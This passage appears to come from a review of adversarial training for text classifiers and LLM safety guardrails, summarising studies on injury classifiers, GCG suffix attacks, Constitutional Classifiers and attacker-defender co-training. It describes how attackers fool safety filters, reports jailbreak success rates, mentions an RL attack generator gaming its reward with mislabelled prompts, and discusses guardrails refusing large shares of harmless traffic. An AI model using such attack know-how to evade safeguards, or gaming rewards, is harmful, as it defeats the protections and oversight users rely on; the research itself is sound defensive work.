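| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from round 1 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus word substitutions (TextFooler) | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus simple imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
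| The same, plus ICE | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Imitation raised accuracy on the later rounds from roughly chance to 6 to 10 points above chance, but automatic word substitution gave little or no protection against samples written by people. On hate speech, ICE improved results on later rounds by only about 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Label quality did not predict which samples would help. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 samples from each method and found correct labels on 51 percent of the word substitutions, 39 percent of the simple imitations and 78 percent of the ICE samples. Simple imitation helped even though most of its labels were wrong, which the researchers found surprising and did not explain.

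The generator needed about 1,000 human attacks to improve accuracy on both later rounds, and 500 were too few. That number understates the human effort, because the classifier had already trained on all 16,900 attacks from the first round. The extra training also lowered accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI. People had written the attacks in those later rounds against other models, and Sinha and colleagues did not ask anyone to attack the new classifier.

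## Does the loop make safety classifiers for language models robust?

Companies that run large language models often add a separate classifier, called a guardrail, that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. It checks each prompt before the model answers, or each answer before the user sees it. The system blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

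Harmful requests are rare, which makes this trade-off severe. Suppose 100 prompts in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 of them but wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. It blocks about 10,000 harmless prompts, so about 99 percent of its refusals are mistakes. The five harmful prompts it misses may still lead to serious damage. Attackers can also send any text, so no perturbation budget limits them. Someone has to check the label of each generated sample, as with samples that people write.

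### Three rounds of attacks on an injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, aimed for a classifier that would almost never miss. They chose a safe stand-in for a dangerous task. A language model continues a short story by one sentence, and the classifier must reject any continuation that injures a character. They trained it on about 166,000 labelled story snippets, then added samples in three rounds:

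1. People wrote 1,492 snippets without assistance.
2. A language model paraphrased the snippets that had fooled the classifier, which added 12,514 more.
3. People produced another 4,904 using a tool that drew on the classifier's gradients to speed up the search.

For every snippet they added, they removed an ordinary one, so the training set stayed the same size.

| Measure | Before the three rounds | After |
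|---|---|---|
| Time to find an error, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find an error, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless snippets blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Attackers needed about twice as long, and there was little sign of the cycling between attacker and defender that can occur with linear classifiers. Samples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its weaknesses were already present in those earlier classifiers.

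Performance on ordinary text did not improve. The classifier had missed only two snippets before, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement, but two misses in about 100,000 snippets would still mean about 2,000 in 100 million. The classifier also blocked a quarter of harmless snippets, because Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold at a 0.18 percent probability of injury. That was acceptable for stories, since the generator could try another sentence and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be close to useless.

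The lead author, Daniel Ziegler, later took a more pessimistic view in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), concluding that the classifier was not robust. It took a colleague about 40 minutes with the tool to find a sentence describing a character's violent death to which the classifier gave only a 0.10 percent probability of injury. The classifier had also barely fitted the adversarial samples. With the threshold at 50 percent, it classified more than 99 percent of the held-out tool-assisted samples as harmless, although most described injuries.

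The post suggests several reasons. The paid attackers tried to push the score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases and the classifier saw few blatant ones. The team updated the model only once while people were using the tool, which let attackers repeat tactics that worked. Ziegler also suspected that the classifier had learned telltale signs of the attack samples, much as image classifiers do in label leaking. Frequent retraining might have prevented this, because samples with those signs would have stopped getting through. dmz therefore did not take the project as proof that the method fails.

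### Many short rounds with an automatic attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, retrained their classifiers far more often. They turned Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion) into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging film reviews. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to find ten tokens (word fragments) to add to the end of a text.

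Each round of attacks on the current model added 200 new samples to a pool. The model then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered text, so it kept training on attacks from earlier rounds. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent in five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5 percent at every model size, while accuracy on unaltered text usually held steady or improved.

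Size alone did not reliably protect a model. Before adversarial training, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review and the largest on fewer than 20 percent, but on spam a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that smaller models needed less in total.

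Robustness carried over to some new attacks. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. When the added tokens came shortly before the end of the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect any model, although Howe and colleagues ran that test with only one random seed. The classifiers may have learned partly where to expect the attack, which would fit Ziegler's suspicion about telltale signs.

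The attacker also kept an advantage in computation. On the spam task, each time the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2 percent success rate by less than doubling its own. This advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues beyond the sizes tested, defence might eventually take less computation than attack.

These results apply only indirectly to safety screening. The closest task used human judgments of which chatbot replies were harmless, and the classifiers got only about 59 to 71 percent of those examples right even without an attack. The attack success rate excludes the examples they already got wrong.

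### Rewarding a generator for the classifier's errors

In the GCG experiments, the attack itself stayed the same. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) tried to train the attacker too, in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. Their guardrail has 300 million parameters, and the generator that writes its training prompts has 7 billion.

They first measured the guardrail's loss on every training example. They discarded the 20 percent with the highest loss as probably mislabelled and fine-tuned the generator on the remaining examples with above-average loss. The generator then wrote 10,000 new prompts for the guardrail to train on. In the next stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward the generator in proportion to the guardrail's loss on its prompts, and trained the guardrail on another 10,000 prompts.

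The table shows results on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot. F1 measures performance at one threshold, while the area under the precision–recall curve summarises performance across all thresholds. Both are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Guardrail | F1 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Before the generated prompts | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| After prompts from the fine-tuned generator | 57.2 | 78.3 |
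| After one round with the rewarded generator | 56.6 | 77.6 |
| After two rounds with the rewarded generator | 47.0 | 69.4 |

On ToxicChat, fine-tuning the generator on hard examples improved one measure and worsened the other. The new prompts probably shifted the guardrail's scores, so the old threshold no longer suited them. The same step raised F1 by 2.0 to 3.5 points on three other test sets. Rewarding the generator for the guardrail's errors brought no further gain on ToxicChat, and a second round left both measures worse than at the start.

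Ilin and colleagues read the generated prompts and found that the generator had exploited the reward. It often wrote an unsafe prompt when asked for a safe one, and vice versa. The resulting wrong labels gave the guardrail a high loss without revealing any real weakness. With less constrained forms of reinforcement learning, the generator's output collapsed into repetitive text, an extreme case of the reduced diversity that loss-maximising searches can cause.

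In a separate experiment, keeping only the ordinary synthetic prompts that resembled real ToxicChat prompts raised F1 from 55 to 77 and the area from 56 to 79. Both final scores were higher than any in the table. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because this one started with a weaker model and its filter used validation examples from the same source as the test.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

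In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model wrote prompts and answers for each category, and other programs translated them, paraphrased them and applied known attack techniques. Most of this resembles fixed augmentation, since the samples depend on the rules rather than on the classifier's current errors. One classifier screens prompts, and another checks the answer as the protected model produces it.

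About 183 people attacked a prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours. None found a method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic.

A later version, limited to chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86 percent to under 5 percent. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. People did not attack this version directly, so the two results do not show that any one classifier both withstood thousands of hours of attack and made few false refusals. Robustness improved with more training data and more types of transformation, which fits the earlier evidence that variety helps.

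The developers adapted their classifiers whenever they noticed weaknesses during development, so their process still amounted to a slow loop run by people. Sharma and colleagues had also tried fine-tuning language models on successful attacks, but the protection did not reliably carry over, for instance from ordinary text to code. This was one reason they turned to separate classifiers.

Further testing exposed weaknesses in the two-classifier design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded mainly with an "exchange classifier", which judges each answer together with its prompt. To save computation, they then added a first check on all traffic that passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, and it passes on about 5.5 percent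 of traffic.

The next table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
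| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with activations (January 2026) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, they would still find one or none by chance about 12 percent of the time. The rewards and questions also changed between tests. No attack in the paid programme got past the two-stage system on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found attacks that did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

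These numbers also don't show how a loop would have compared. Cunningham and colleagues trained on synthetic data as before, but apparently also on some human attacks, since they mention excluding from one test the people whose attacks had been used in training.

### Ten guardrails on new prompts

The results so far come from the classifiers' own developers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guardrails from several organisations on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, scored 91.0 percent on the public prompts and 33.8 percent on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 percentage points.

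The new set is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and only 10 of its prompts were harmless, compared with about 500 of the public ones. Neither fact explains Qwen3Guard's drop. Even if it got every harmless public prompt right, it must have caught about 85 percent of the harmful ones to score 91.0 percent overall. At that rate it would have scored about 86 percent on the new set. Young suggests public test prompts may have leaked into the training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, since they were written to probe particular weaknesses.

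The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loop. The guardrails differ in size, training data and definitions of harmful content, and Young did not compare versions of the same guardrail trained with and without repeated attacks. A large drop could come from a loop that covered too few kinds of attack or from ordinary training on familiar prompts. The test does show that a high score on public prompts is poor evidence of robustness to new ones.

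### Training attacker and defender together

Two projects in 2026 continued earlier work on training attackers and defenders together, but their defenders are chat models that answer or refuse requests, not classifiers that screen text. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) updated an attacker and a defender in turn and also rewarded the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests. On one standard test, the attack success rate fell from 18.8 to 4.7 percent, but on a set of older jailbreaks it fell only from 39.3 to 24.0 percent. The defender also answered fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, with the share falling from 99.2 to 88.8 percent. The attacker had settled on a narrow set of strategies, which may explain the weaker protection against unfamiliar attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI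 saw the same narrowing when the attacker faced a single defender, and found that training it against many different defenders produced more varied attacks. In a smaller controlled experiment, they also found that a defender trained against an attacker that kept learning was more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against attackers with frozen weights. None of the classifier studies compared learning attackers with frozen ones.
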